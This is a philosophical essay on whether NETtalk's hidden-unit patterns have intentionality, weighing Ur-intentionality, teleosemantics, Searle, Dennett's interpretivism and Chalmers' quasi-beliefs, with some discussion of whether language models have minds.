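Millikan holds that icons are true or false. Hutto disagrees, because truth requires a proposition, and we find out which proposition someone believes by seeing which descriptions they accept. In his example, Farah believes that her homework is due on 21 March but denies that it is due on the first day of spring, because she doesn't know they are the same day. We can't test a frog this way. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes an error, because snapping evolved to catch flies, but it does not misclassify the pellet as a fly. Hutto prefers to say that the frog responds to what its surroundings offer it, such as something to eat,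 and warns that even "eatable" is our concept, not the frog's.

Farah's test can't be applied to NETtalk either, because the network has no way to accept one description of a "c" and reject another. If Hutto is right, we don't have to decide whether its hidden patterns are about sounds or articulations, which always go together in its output code.

Hutto ties truth to creatures comparing their responses. Following Donald Davidson, he describes a child who learns the word "table" from a teacher. Both respond to the table, and the teacher notices when the child's response is like the teacher's own. To acquire the idea of a belief that could be false, the child must also learn to compare the teacher's responses with its own. NETtalk's training included only the teacher's comparison. The training program compared the network's outputs with a transcriber's symbols, but the network made no comparisons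 itself.

### Targets without correctness conditions

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, urge philosophers to give up the assumption that intentionality always involves content. In their 2017 book *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin call intentionality without content "Ur-intentionality", from the German prefix for something original. They still think that content requires correctness conditions. In the 1990s Hutto held that basic states have content, and argued that they must therefore have correctness conditions of some sort. In the later view, basic states have neither. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, similarly distinguishes being directed at an object from having content.

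*On Ur-intentionality* (Soutif and Márquez, 2021) lists four marks of Ur-intentionality. The organism is sensitive to information, meaning that its states vary with features of its surroundings. Biological norms apply to it, so it can go wrong. Its relation to its target is extensional, meaning that it does not pick out the target under one description rather than another. The target is an object in the world. Such an organism can fail without being mistaken, because it does not take things to be a certain way.

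Hutto and Myin developed this view by modifying teleosemantics, which they consider the best naturalistic theory of intentionality. They accept that a history of selection can explain why a frog's snapping is directed at flies, but they don't think it can explain how the frog's state represents something *as* a fly, because that history doesn't favour one description of the prey over another. They discuss combining all the correct descriptions, so that the frog represents its prey as small, dark, moving, nutritious, good for its fitness and a fly. But content that depends on the distant past would not cause the tongue to move, and Hutto and Myin see no need for it, because the frog's present sensitivity and its ancestors' success already explain the snapping.

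Hutto and Myin also distinguish biological norms from norms of truth. A state's function determines what it ought to do, but they argue that a state can be true or false only if there are norms like those of language users, who hold themselves to standards beyond themselves. They conclude that content begins with social practices. This seems circular if taking part in a practice already requires states with content, a difficulty that Heras-Escribano (2025) was still trying to resolve in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*. Ur-intentionality is meant to break the circle, since creatures whose minds had targets but no content could begin to take part in a practice.

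### Does a function stop short of truth?

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Hutto and Myin confuse the demand that a state can be true or false with the demand that it present its object under a description, as Farah's belief presents the date. They argue that Millikan's theory meets the first demand and doesn't need to meet the second. They agree with Hutto and Myin that correlation is not content. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they have no job that depends on matching it. A bee dance does have such a job, because dancing and watching evolved together and the watchers need to reach the nectar. If the dance doesn't match the nectar's location, Mann and Pain count it as false.

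NETtalk fits this account well. Its first layer of weights produces the hidden pattern, its second layer responds to that pattern, and back-propagation adjusted both layers to reduce the same error. If having a mapping it is supposed to preserve is enough to make a state true or false, then the hidden pattern that gives "have" the vowel of "gave" is false.

Hutto and Myin can answer that the mapping is only a condition for doing a job, and that a system can do its job badly without having false content. Mann and Pain's example of automatic headlights makes this answer attractive. A light sensor turns the headlights on when it gets dark, and it can fail by turning them on in daylight. The designers intended its signal to match the light level, and the match explains why the headlights work. But we can fully explain the failure without attributing false content to the signal.

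A similar dispute arose when Hutto and Myin presented their view on the Brains blog. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson objected with an example that resembles NETtalk's training. A young songbird hears an adult's song and may then stay silent for months. When it starts to sing, it sings poorly, much as a baby babbles, but it listens to itself and slowly comes to match the adult. Birds that can't hear never learn the song. Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a representation of the song, because its brain calculates the difference between that song and its own. Myin replied that hearing the adult changes the structure of the bird's brain in ways that affect its later learning. In Myin's view, describing these changes in synapses as stored information adds nothing to the explanation.

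Myin's reply works better for NETtalk than for the bird. NETtalk also began by babbling and improved through an error signal, but its target outputs were in a file outside the network, and a separate program compared its outputs with them. We can explain its learning by changes in the weights alone. The bird has to match a song that it no longer hears, so something in its brain has to supply the target, as the file did for NETtalk. That seems to count as a stand-in for the song, at least in Haugeland's sense.

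### Is contentless directedness too weak?

O'Brien and Opie (2015) argue in *Behaviourism Redux* that appeals to contentless intentionality repeat the mistake of the behaviourists, who tried to explain what animals do by their histories of stimulus and response. In O'Brien and Opie's view, behaviourism failed because the stimuli an animal receives at any moment are too meagre to account for the richness of its behaviour. They think evolution and learning may explain why there are animals that avoid traps, but that explaining how an animal avoids the trap in front of it requires internal states that represent the trap.

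This objection is much stronger for animals than for NETtalk. The seven letters in the window usually contain enough information to determine the sound, so the stimulus is not meagre. NETtalk's history explains why its weights suit English, and the weighted sums explain how it pronounces "cat" now. The second explanation is as immediate as O'Brien and Opie require, and it doesn't refer to content.

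Hutto and Myin deny that Ur-intentionality reduces to stimulus and response. Citing Fermín Fulda's work on bacteria, they argue for a third possibility between representing the world and responding to it mechanically. They say living agents adapt to their circumstances and are not "slavish responders". This may be a good defence of Ur-intentionality in bacteria, but it excludes NETtalk, which is a slavish responder. Once trained, NETtalk gives the same output every time it receives the same seven letters.

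O'Brien and Opie propose a kind of content that is weaker than a proposition but stronger than mere directedness. An X-ray image represents bone because its variations in brightness resemble those in the bone's density, and they suggest that brains represent things in the same way. They mention connectionism as evidence that neural systems can process information in this form. They admit that resemblance leaves content somewhat indeterminate, but point out that an X-ray is precise enough for a doctor to diagnose cancer. Hutto and Myin could accept nearly all of this, since they too explain an organism's success by correspondences between its states and its surroundings. They would deny only that such a correspondence is content. The doctor supplies the standard for reading the X-ray correctly, but NETtalk's hidden layer has no such reader.

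Soutif and Márquez think that teleosemantics loses something in its explanation of basic cognition if content is removed. They would still ascribe content to simple creatures, but without committing to the view that it is a real part of the creatures' minds.

### Flames and rusty bowls

Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, argue that the marks of directedness without content are too easy to find. One of these marks is specificity, which means responding to some things and not others. Water meets this condition because it mixes with wine and not with oil, but nobody thinks that water is directed at wine.

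A defender might add that the system has to survive the interaction, which the water does not, because it turns into diluted wine. Abramova and Villalobos answer with a rusting metal bowl, which remains a bowl while its iron reacts selectively with water and oxygen. If the defender objects that the bowl does nothing to preserve itself, they offer flames and stars, whose reactions help to sustain themselves. The defender then has to either attribute Ur-intentionality to a candle flame or explain why it begins with living things.

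Hutto and Satne can appeal to history to distinguish a bacterium from a flame. A bacterium moves towards sugar because its ancestors survived by doing so, whereas the success of earlier flames doesn't explain how a flame burns. Unlike a flame, NETtalk does nothing to keep itself in existence, but its weights are what they are because earlier changes to them reduced its errors. It therefore has a better claim to Ur-intentionality than a flame if history is what matters, and a worse one if self-maintenance is. Animals have both, so the frog example doesn't show which one Ur-intentionality depends on.

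Abramova and Villalobos also argue that directedness is an "anthropomorphic projection", something observers ascribe to living things, rather than a property of the organism. Rowlands raises a different doubt in *Hard Problems of Intentionality* (2015). As *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024) explains, the frog's mechanism is related to a fly in exactly the same way as to the fly's undetached parts. We therefore can't say what the frog is directed at without saying under what aspect, and an extensional relation has no aspects.

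*The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* accepts the notion but says nobody has explained how directedness arises. It proposes that directedness arises through perceptual learning, in which an animal comes to perceive what its surroundings allow it to do. Individual learning would then be a source of directedness alongside evolution, and NETtalk would need it to be one. But NETtalk doesn't move about or act on its surroundings, so it doesn't learn in this way.

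### Keeping a grip

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, agree that there is intentionality without content, but think Hutto and Satne describe it badly. They base their alternative, skilled intentionality, on affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with the right abilities. A girl who can't ride a bicycle may know that bicycles are for riding. Once she has learned, the pedals and handlebars offer her movements she can make without thinking. She senses when she is losing her balance and corrects it at once. The norm she follows is to keep a good grip on the situation rather than to describe it correctly.

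Animals have skilled intentionality too. A tick hangs from a branch until it smells the butyric acid on a mammal's skin, drops, runs about in the fur until it finds warmth, and burrows in. These few features stand out to the tick because of how it lives. Questions of truth and correctness arise only in certain human activities, such as science and law. Kiverstein and Rietveld therefore reject the division of intentionality into two forms, and attribute the difference to the activities in which people use their skills.

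Reading aloud shows why this correction is useful. A fluent reader says "cell" with an /s/ as automatically as the girl turns a corner, but the word also has a correct pronunciation, which a teacher can point out. Both norms apply to the same skilled act. NETtalk produces the same /s/ without skill in Kiverstein and Rietveld's sense, because nothing in the trained network registers that an output is wrong, and the network has no concerns that would make one sound matter more to it than another.

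### Can NETtalk mispronounce a word?

Hutto's 1999 argument is explicitly about connectionist networks, but the theory that supplies its correctness conditions appeals to natural selection, and Hutto says that organisms can make mistakes in a way that "mere mechanisms cannot". A network in a frog's brain could share in the functions that evolution gave the frog, whereas NETtalk ran on a computer and was not part of an organism. To cover NETtalk, the theory would have to accept training in place of natural selection.

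The later view is a little more open on this point, because Hutto and Satne allow learning histories as well as natural selection to explain what an organism targets, but they still speak of organisms. Abramova and Villalobos quote an earlier statement by Hutto that this intentionality is an attitude of the whole organism, not a property of its inner states. By contrast, a system's inner states show quasi-intentionality through their role in a task. Even if Hutto and Myin counted NETtalk as directed at pronunciation, it would not follow that the hidden pattern for the "c" of "cat" was directed at anything by itself.

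Suppose we set these limits aside and let training count. Even if NETtalk's states have no correctness conditions, it can still get "have" wrong, because mispronouncing a word is different from saying something false. A visitor who rhymes "have" with "gave" in "I have a ticket" still says something true if the visitor has a ticket. The pronunciation is wrong because English speakers have a standard for how the word should sound. We can apply that standard to the sounds from NETtalk's synthesiser, as we could to the sounds from a look-up table, without supposing that any inner state is true or false. Pronunciation is therefore an example of a performance that can succeed or fail without making a claim.

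This is a point in favour of Ur-intentionality, but a failure still has to be a failure to hit a particular target. When a frog snaps at a pellet, this counts as a miss because flies fed its ancestors and pellets did not. NETtalk's history seems to make the symbols in its training file its target, so a network that had learned a transcriber's consistent mistake would hit its target every time while mispronouncing English. An account that gives up correctness conditions doesn't have to explain what NETtalk's states represent about English, but it still has to establish whether they are directed at English.

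Hutto's earlier view faces the same problem, since a function that depended only on the file would make the transcriber's mistake correct. But like Shea's theory, it has the advantage that a hidden pattern can be incorrect even when the output is right. If hidden patterns have no correctness conditions, we can say only that such a pattern would usually have led to the wrong sound.

### Aboutness in the choice of weights

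These theories mostly concern passing states, such as the frog's when it sees a fly. Verhaegh, drawing on Kant, looks for aboutness in the weights instead. Kant called a judgment determinant if it places a particular thing under a general concept already given, as in "This rose is red". Such a judgment is objective if it is meant to hold for everyone, unlike "The room seems warm to me". Verhaegh argues that a network's output can implement a judgment that is both determinant and objective. In Verhaegh's example, someone uses a network with two inputs and one output to work out when a sentence with "or" is true. Given 0 and 1, the network outputs 1, which implements the judgment that an "or" sentence is true if its first part is false and its second part is true. Similarly, NETtalk's output for "cat" could implement the judgment that this "c" has the sound /k/.

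The choice of weights is not such a judgment, but it can lead to one, so Verhaegh calls its intentionality "pre-determinant" and compares it to the thought that the devil is an Englishman. This thought is not literally true, but it might lead someone to predict, correctly, that an English business partner will steal documents from a safe. The connection between the thought and the prediction cannot be merely accidental. A pre-determinant judgment is good or bad according to how well it leads to valuable truths, and need not be true or false.

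This account describes some features of NETtalk very well. The same weights are used for every word, so they are not about any particular "c". Weights that get 95% of phonemes right are better than weights that get 82%, but it isn't natural to call either set a false statement about English. The account can also treat Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks alike, because their different weights produce much the same judgments.

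Verhaegh extends the idea to learning by treating it as a series of choices of weights. If the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 give a high error, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give a lower one, the series points to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 as the next weights to try. Similarly, NETtalk's training program smoothed its changes to the weights, so each change partly continued in the direction of earlier ones. Verhaegh compares such a series to research in progress, which can point towards a result before anyone has reached it.

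But it is unclear what the proposal implies once training is over. Verhaegh counts the learning algorithm as part of the network, so a network in this sense keeps selecting weights as long as it learns. A trained NETtalk no longer selects weights but keeps the ones back-propagation produced, and we need some further reason to say that these are still directed at pronunciation.

The proposal also applies too widely to explain what is special about NETtalk's hidden layer. Training selected the weights of the version without hidden units for the same purpose, so that version would also have pre-determinant intentionality, although it has no inner states. Someone who turns a radio dial until the news comes through has also chosen a setting that leads to true statements, but the dial's position is not about the news. Verhaegh could reply that the radio only passes on other people's judgments,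 whereas NETtalk produces new ones. That is a real difference only if NETtalk's outputs count as judgments.

Verhaegh says that a network's outputs are judgments only in an interpretive context, in which someone uses the network and takes its outputs to stand for something. Without that context, the outputs may have no intentionality, so the weights may not lead to any. If NETtalk's 26 output units lit a row of lamps in an empty room, the same training could have produced the same weights, but on this account those weights might not be about English.

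## Does the aboutness belong to the network or to its interpreters?

A critic can say that NETtalk's users supplied its aboutness, since people chose the codes for its letters and sounds, wrote the transcriptions and attached the synthesiser. A weaver could instead use the same network to control a loom, connecting the output for "velar" to a red thread and the one for "stop" to a blue thread, and treating the training file as a set of patterns for cloth. The network's calculations would be unchanged. On this view, NETtalk without its users is just arithmetic and is no more about English than about cloth.

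The inputs are equally open to reinterpretation. In 1988 Ning Qian and Sejnowski trained a network similar in design to NETtalk to predict the local structure of proteins from a window of amino acids instead of letters. Its weights differed from NETtalk's, and someone who found NETtalk's weights without any labels might work out that they suit English spelling. But this would only reveal where the weights came from, much as tree rings reveal a tree's age, and would not show that anything in the network is about English.

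### Three kinds of thirst

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes a 1992 passage in which Searle compares three statements about thirst. "I am thirsty" reports a real intentional state, since it involves a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because the lawn is only in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls these intrinsic (his word for original), as-if and derived intentionality, respectively.

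NETtalk's output /k/, like the French sentence, gets its meaning from the way people use it, in this case phoneticians. The hidden pattern for the "c" of "cat" is more like the lawn. Nobody had agreed on a meaning for it or used it to communicate, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied what such patterns did only after training had produced them. If Searle is right, the pattern may not even have borrowed aboutness. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain where that aboutness comes from, and the source is probably the outputs that the pattern drives.

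As Allen (2001) explains in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, Searle argues that a program could converse as well as a person without understanding anything, so we can ascribe intentional states to it only in a metaphorical sense that depends on its users. In his famous example, a person in a room who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for answering Chinese notes with other Chinese characters. The person does everything that a program would do, and may answer perfectly, without understanding the notes or the answers.

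The person in Searle's Chinese room follows rules for handling symbols, but NETtalk contains no rules about letters. Searle replied to connectionists in 1990 by replacing the room with a gymnasium full of people, each doing the work of one unit in a network, and none of them understands Chinese either. NETtalk is small enough for one person to run by hand. For each letter, that person would add up 640 weights and thresholds to get the hidden activations, then do 2,080 multiplications to get the outputs, without learning that the inputs are letters. Replacing symbols with a network therefore doesn't avoid the argument.

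The argument proves less than it seems to, because the claim was that the pattern of 80 numbers was about pronunciation, not that the person doing the sums had states about it. Someone can copy out a letter in a language they can't read, and the copy is still meaningful. Searle would answer that the letter's meaning comes from people who know the language, and he could fairly ask where the meaning of the 80 numbers comes from.

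Another argument that goes back to Searle is that simulating a hurricane on a computer doesn't make anything wet, so simulating a brain wouldn't produce a mind. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply that a simulated calculator really does add, and the argument just assumes that minds are like hurricanes rather than calculators. The paper is about consciousness, but the reply works for aboutness too. NETtalk was a network simulated on an ordinary computer, and it really did turn letters into phonemes. Whether it also had states about those phonemes depends on what aboutness requires, which the hurricane comparison doesn't establish.

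### Categories that nobody supplied

De Sousa thought a device that found its own categories would escape Searle's objection. Rosenberg's version of NETtalk partly did this, since it separated vowels from consonants although nothing in its output code marked that distinction. The separation doesn't depend on an interpreter, because the distances between the hidden patterns are the same whether or not anyone measures them.

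A system can sort things without being about them. A river sorts gravel by size, and nobody thinks the gravel banks are about size. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about research on image classifiers, although they believe that language models have minds. Researchers may find the image that most activates a unit, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the researchers supplied the label "snout". If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would not show that you were thinking about Argentina. They accept that something could make a unit's state about snouts, but deny that researchers have found it with these methods.

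Showing that a network forms its own categories therefore answers only part of the objection. People did not draw the line between vowels and consonants in Rosenberg's network, but they may still be the only ones who interpret it that way. Unlike the river, the network has groupings that help to select sounds, and training kept them for that reason. Theories based on use and training rely on this difference. A follower of Searle can reply that a useful grouping is still not literally about vowels, just as a lawn that needs water is not literally thirsty.

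### Dennett's reply

Dennett accepts that the meaning of a machine's states comes from outside the machine, and says the same of people. Dennett and Haugeland imagine moving Jones to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only trained biologists can tell from horses. Jones looks out of the window and sees one. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether Jones now wrongly believes there is a horse outside or rightly believes there is a schmorse. Dennett thinks there is no such deeper fact, and that we have to decide what to say about Jones by the same practical rules we use for the soft-drink machine in Panama.

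Dennett also compares a shopping list on paper with a memorised one. The written list has derived intentionality. Whatever stores the items in your brain does the same job, and Dennett thinks its intentionality is derived in just the same way.

If all intentionality is derived, we need to know what it derives from. Sentences can get their meaning from speakers, but speakers can't get theirs from other speakers without an infinite regress. According to Allen, Dennett's answer in 1987 was that human intentionality derives from the body's role as a survival machine for its genes, so we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they are for. This ends the regress because natural selection has no beliefs of its own to explain. It also means that states can be about things without an interpreter. If a mindless process can make people's mental states about something, it is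 harder to deny that back-propagation can do the same for a network's states merely because the network did not give itself a purpose. The cases still differ, because people chose NETtalk's training file and nobody chose the environment in which humans evolved.

Dennett bases his account of belief on the intentional stance. To take this stance towards a system, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. On his account, any system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, describes the wider family of interpretivist views, on which a subject has the mental states that best rationalise its actions, given certain constraints. As Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries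 or Like Librarians?* (2024), such views can distinguish people from apples, because beliefs and desires explain people's behaviour well but apples' behaviour badly.

Interpretivism doesn't let interpreters decide what a system believes, since their predictions may fail, but it does invite the worry that they are projecting. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss this worry about the "characters" that language models simulate in conversation. Those they call illusionists think a character is only an anthropomorphic projection in the user's mind. Jonathan Birch defends this view by arguing that several models may take turns simulating one character, so no single thing would have the mind. NETtalk doesn't have this problem, since it is one network with one set of weights, but it does little that a belief could explain.

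### What would a belief about "c" predict?

Saying that NETtalk takes the "c" of "cat" to be hard wouldn't help us predict anything that we couldn't get from a complete table of its inputs and outputs, since the table would include every phoneme the network could ever produce. But attributing beliefs to a person wouldn't improve on a complete table of everything that person will ever do, either. Dennett can therefore require only that attributing a belief be useful to someone who doesn't have the table.

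Someone could predict what Rosenberg's version would output for new words by looking them up in a dictionary and assuming that it always knows the correct sound. They would be right nine times out of ten, without doing any of its sums. But they would do just as well by assuming only that it usually gives the dictionary's sound. Similarly, we can rely on a good clock without supposing that it believes anything about the time.

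Beliefs are more useful when they combine with other beliefs and with desires. A child who takes the "c" of "cat" to be hard may say that "cat" starts like "kit", write "kat", or correct a friend who gets it wrong. A child who wants to be silly may say "sat" on purpose. NETtalk can do none of this. Saying that it takes this "c" to be hard lets us predict only that it will output /k/. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, so he could accept NETtalk as a believer of the simplest kind, but saying that it has a belief about "c" would then mean very little.

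The description does add information in some cases where the network gets a word wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its outputs for the "c" of "cat" are 0.8 for "velar", 0.9 for "stop" and 0.4 for "voiced", with the rest at 0. The angle to the code for /g/ is about 17 degrees and the angle to the code for /k/ is about 19, so the program picks /g/ and the synthesiser says "gat". We might say that the network took the "c" to be hard but got the voicing wrong. This suggests that a small change would correct the mistake, and lowering "voiced" to 0.3 would give "cat". A table of phonemes would list only /g/. But the evidence for this description comes from the network's activations, so we are no longer judging the network by its behaviour alone.

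### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers uses the interpretivist's test for quasi-belief, which is whether a system's behaviour can be interpreted as showing beliefs, but leaves open whether a system that passes really believes anything. In passages Congdon quotes, Chalmers explains that most philosophers don't think interpretable behaviour is enough for belief, and that the new term gives "many of the benefits of interpretivism without the costs". When a language model helps someone with a puzzle, we can say that it quasi-desires to help and quasi-believes that a certain answer is correct, and use this to predict what it will do next.

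Chalmers admits that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-beliefs. A Roomba with a map quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space, and quasi-desires to cross it. By this standard, NETtalk quasi-believes that the "c" of "cat" is hard and quasi-desires to pronounce it correctly. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. This is a problem for a theory of belief, but less so for the definition of quasi-belief, which was never meant to pick out real believers.

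Congdon also objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about the person talking to it, although talking to a present-day model seems different in kind. Congdon adds that a language model's quasi-beliefs may reverse as soon as someone asks it to play a villain. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough. NETtalk is much more consistent than any language model, since users can't persuade it to change a pronunciation. Its quasi-beliefs are stable but much thinner, because they lack variety.

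Chandaria and colleagues accept that quasi-beliefs are useful for prediction, but point out that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system really believes something or only acts as if it does. Language models make this harder because they are trained to imitate people, whereas an animal that behaves as if it were in pain did not learn to do so by copying other animals in pain. NETtalk was trained to reproduce a person's choices, so imitation could also explain its success at pronouncing English.

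A system's behaviour determines its quasi-beliefs, whereas quasi-intentionality depends on the role of its inner states, so the two can come apart:

| System | Quasi-belief that this "c" is hard | Inner states directed at pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | Yes | Yes, if their role in the task is enough |
| Look-up table with the same outputs | Yes | No |
| NETtalk without hidden units | Yes, where it gets the "c" right | No |
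| NETtalk with a fault that swaps each chosen phoneme for a random one | No | Same hidden patterns as before the fault |

The faulty version of the network makes noises that nobody could interpret as attempts at English. But its hidden patterns still group the letters in the same way and drive the output units as they did before. Much as a pianist still knows a piece when the piano is broken, these patterns may well still be about the same things.

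In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers also recommends interpreting a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour in terms of attitudes such as belief. The look-up table and NETtalk would then no longer have to receive the same interpretation. Goldstein and Levinstein also test for a mind by looking for both inner representations and dispositions to act.

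### The case for minds in language models

Cappelen and Dever are not interpretivists, and they deny that their argument depends on any theory of what minds are. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then add general links between mental states: something that answers questions correctly usually knows the answers, something that acts has intentions, and something with intentions has goals. They conclude that language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". In their view, Searle's room shows at most that the evidence could mislead us. A person holding a knife over a corpse could also be innocent, but that bare possibility is little reason to doubt their guilt.

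The matching observation about NETtalk would be that it read the word "cat" aloud. Many listeners would say so, but they would say the same of DECtalk and of the version of NETtalk without hidden units, so we can't learn anything about hidden patterns from it. NETtalk's reading also has much weaker links to other mental states than a language model's answering does. Cappelen and Dever criticise a view they call atomism, on which a language model answers questions but doesn't know anything. They argue that knowledge explains why the model keeps getting related questions right. Atomism about NETtalk is easier to defend. Getting "cat" right does make NETtalk more likely to get "cot" right, but NETtalk does nothing else that goals or intentions could help to explain.

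Cappelen and Dever's reply to Searle applies better to networks. They imagine Alex, who believes that quarks come in three colours. Alex's thought has that content because the sentence already had it in English. Even Alex's perceptual beliefs have their content because evolution selected perceptual systems to represent such things. So if getting content from outside prevented a system from having beliefs, Alex would have none either. Cappelen and Dever also think that people can follow rules that exist only outside their heads. A speaker could follow the rules of grammar simply because a linguist corrected every mistake. By that reasoning, NETtalk could follow the rules of English pronunciation because a training file corrects it, even if the network contains no rules.

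Content can merely originate outside a system, or it can continue to depend on the system's users, as Searle's derived intentionality does. Alex learned about quarks from other people, but they can't change what Alex believes just by reading Alex's thoughts differently. The weaver, however, can change what NETtalk's outputs mean by attaching them to a loom, so Cappelen and Dever's reply doesn't show that the outputs have their content independently of users. The reply may work for the hidden patterns if training determined what they are about, because the weaver can't change how the network was trained. But the weaver could still give the patterns a new function, as the owners in Panama could with the drinks machine.

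### The case for meaningless outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises that a language model's outputs are strictly meaningless, although people can still learn from them. The first premise is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions. In their example, Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that Sita has said something false, and they infer that her intention helped determine what "bat" meant. The second premise is that language models lack such intentions.

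The first premise hardly applies to NETtalk, because reading aloud is not asserting. An actor can read Sita's sentence from a script without meaning either kind of bat, and the word sounds the same either way. Where pronunciation depends on meaning, as with "read", the writer's intention matters, not the reader's.

NETtalk's phoneme symbols need a connection to the sounds they stand for. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words get their reference from their history of use in a community. Someone who has only false information about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by using the name that others have used for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that the speaker must also intend to use the name as others do. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not referring to the emperor. NETtalk has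 no such intention, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg did intend its /k/ to stand for the usual sound. That seems enough to give its outputs derived meaning, so even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about language models, their argument doesn't show that NETtalk's outputs are meaningless.

The second premise matters more for the hidden patterns. One reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for it is that a language model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the model's input code, but later layers adjust each vector to fit the surrounding words. On a smaller scale, NETtalk similarly produces different hidden patterns for the "c" in "cat" and "cell", although its input code for the letter is the same.

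They also argue that nothing in a model's vectors indicates that they encode language rather than amino acids or "the brain activity of a fish". This applies equally to NETtalk, as the protein network shows. But the problem is not obviously unique to machines, since nothing in the electrical activity of a single neuron indicates what it encodes either.

Their account of what models lack comes close to describing NETtalk. People seldom think explicitly about what their words mean, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit beliefs. These are internal representations that correspond to the things they are about and vary systematically with those things' properties. An implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. NETtalk's hidden patterns vary systematically with letters and their sounds, and they drive its outputs. But they may not be about the right subject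 matter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a language model has implicit beliefs at all, they are about statistical correlations between pieces of text, because training rewarded only the prediction of text. By the same reasoning, any implicit beliefs in NETtalk would be about which symbols in the training file usually go with which letters. This is also the interpretation that was hardest to rule out using theories based on training.

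### A mark of the mental?

Some of the resistance to finding aboutness in NETtalk comes from Brentano's view that only minds have it. If that were true, a hidden-unit pattern about the letter "c" would make NETtalk a small mind. The philosopher Paul Schweizer proposes that we stop treating intentionality as the mark of the mental. Whether the pattern is about "c" would then be a separate question from whether NETtalk has a mind. But his proposal does not settle whether the pattern is about anything. Sentences are about things without being mental, and they depend on people to interpret them.
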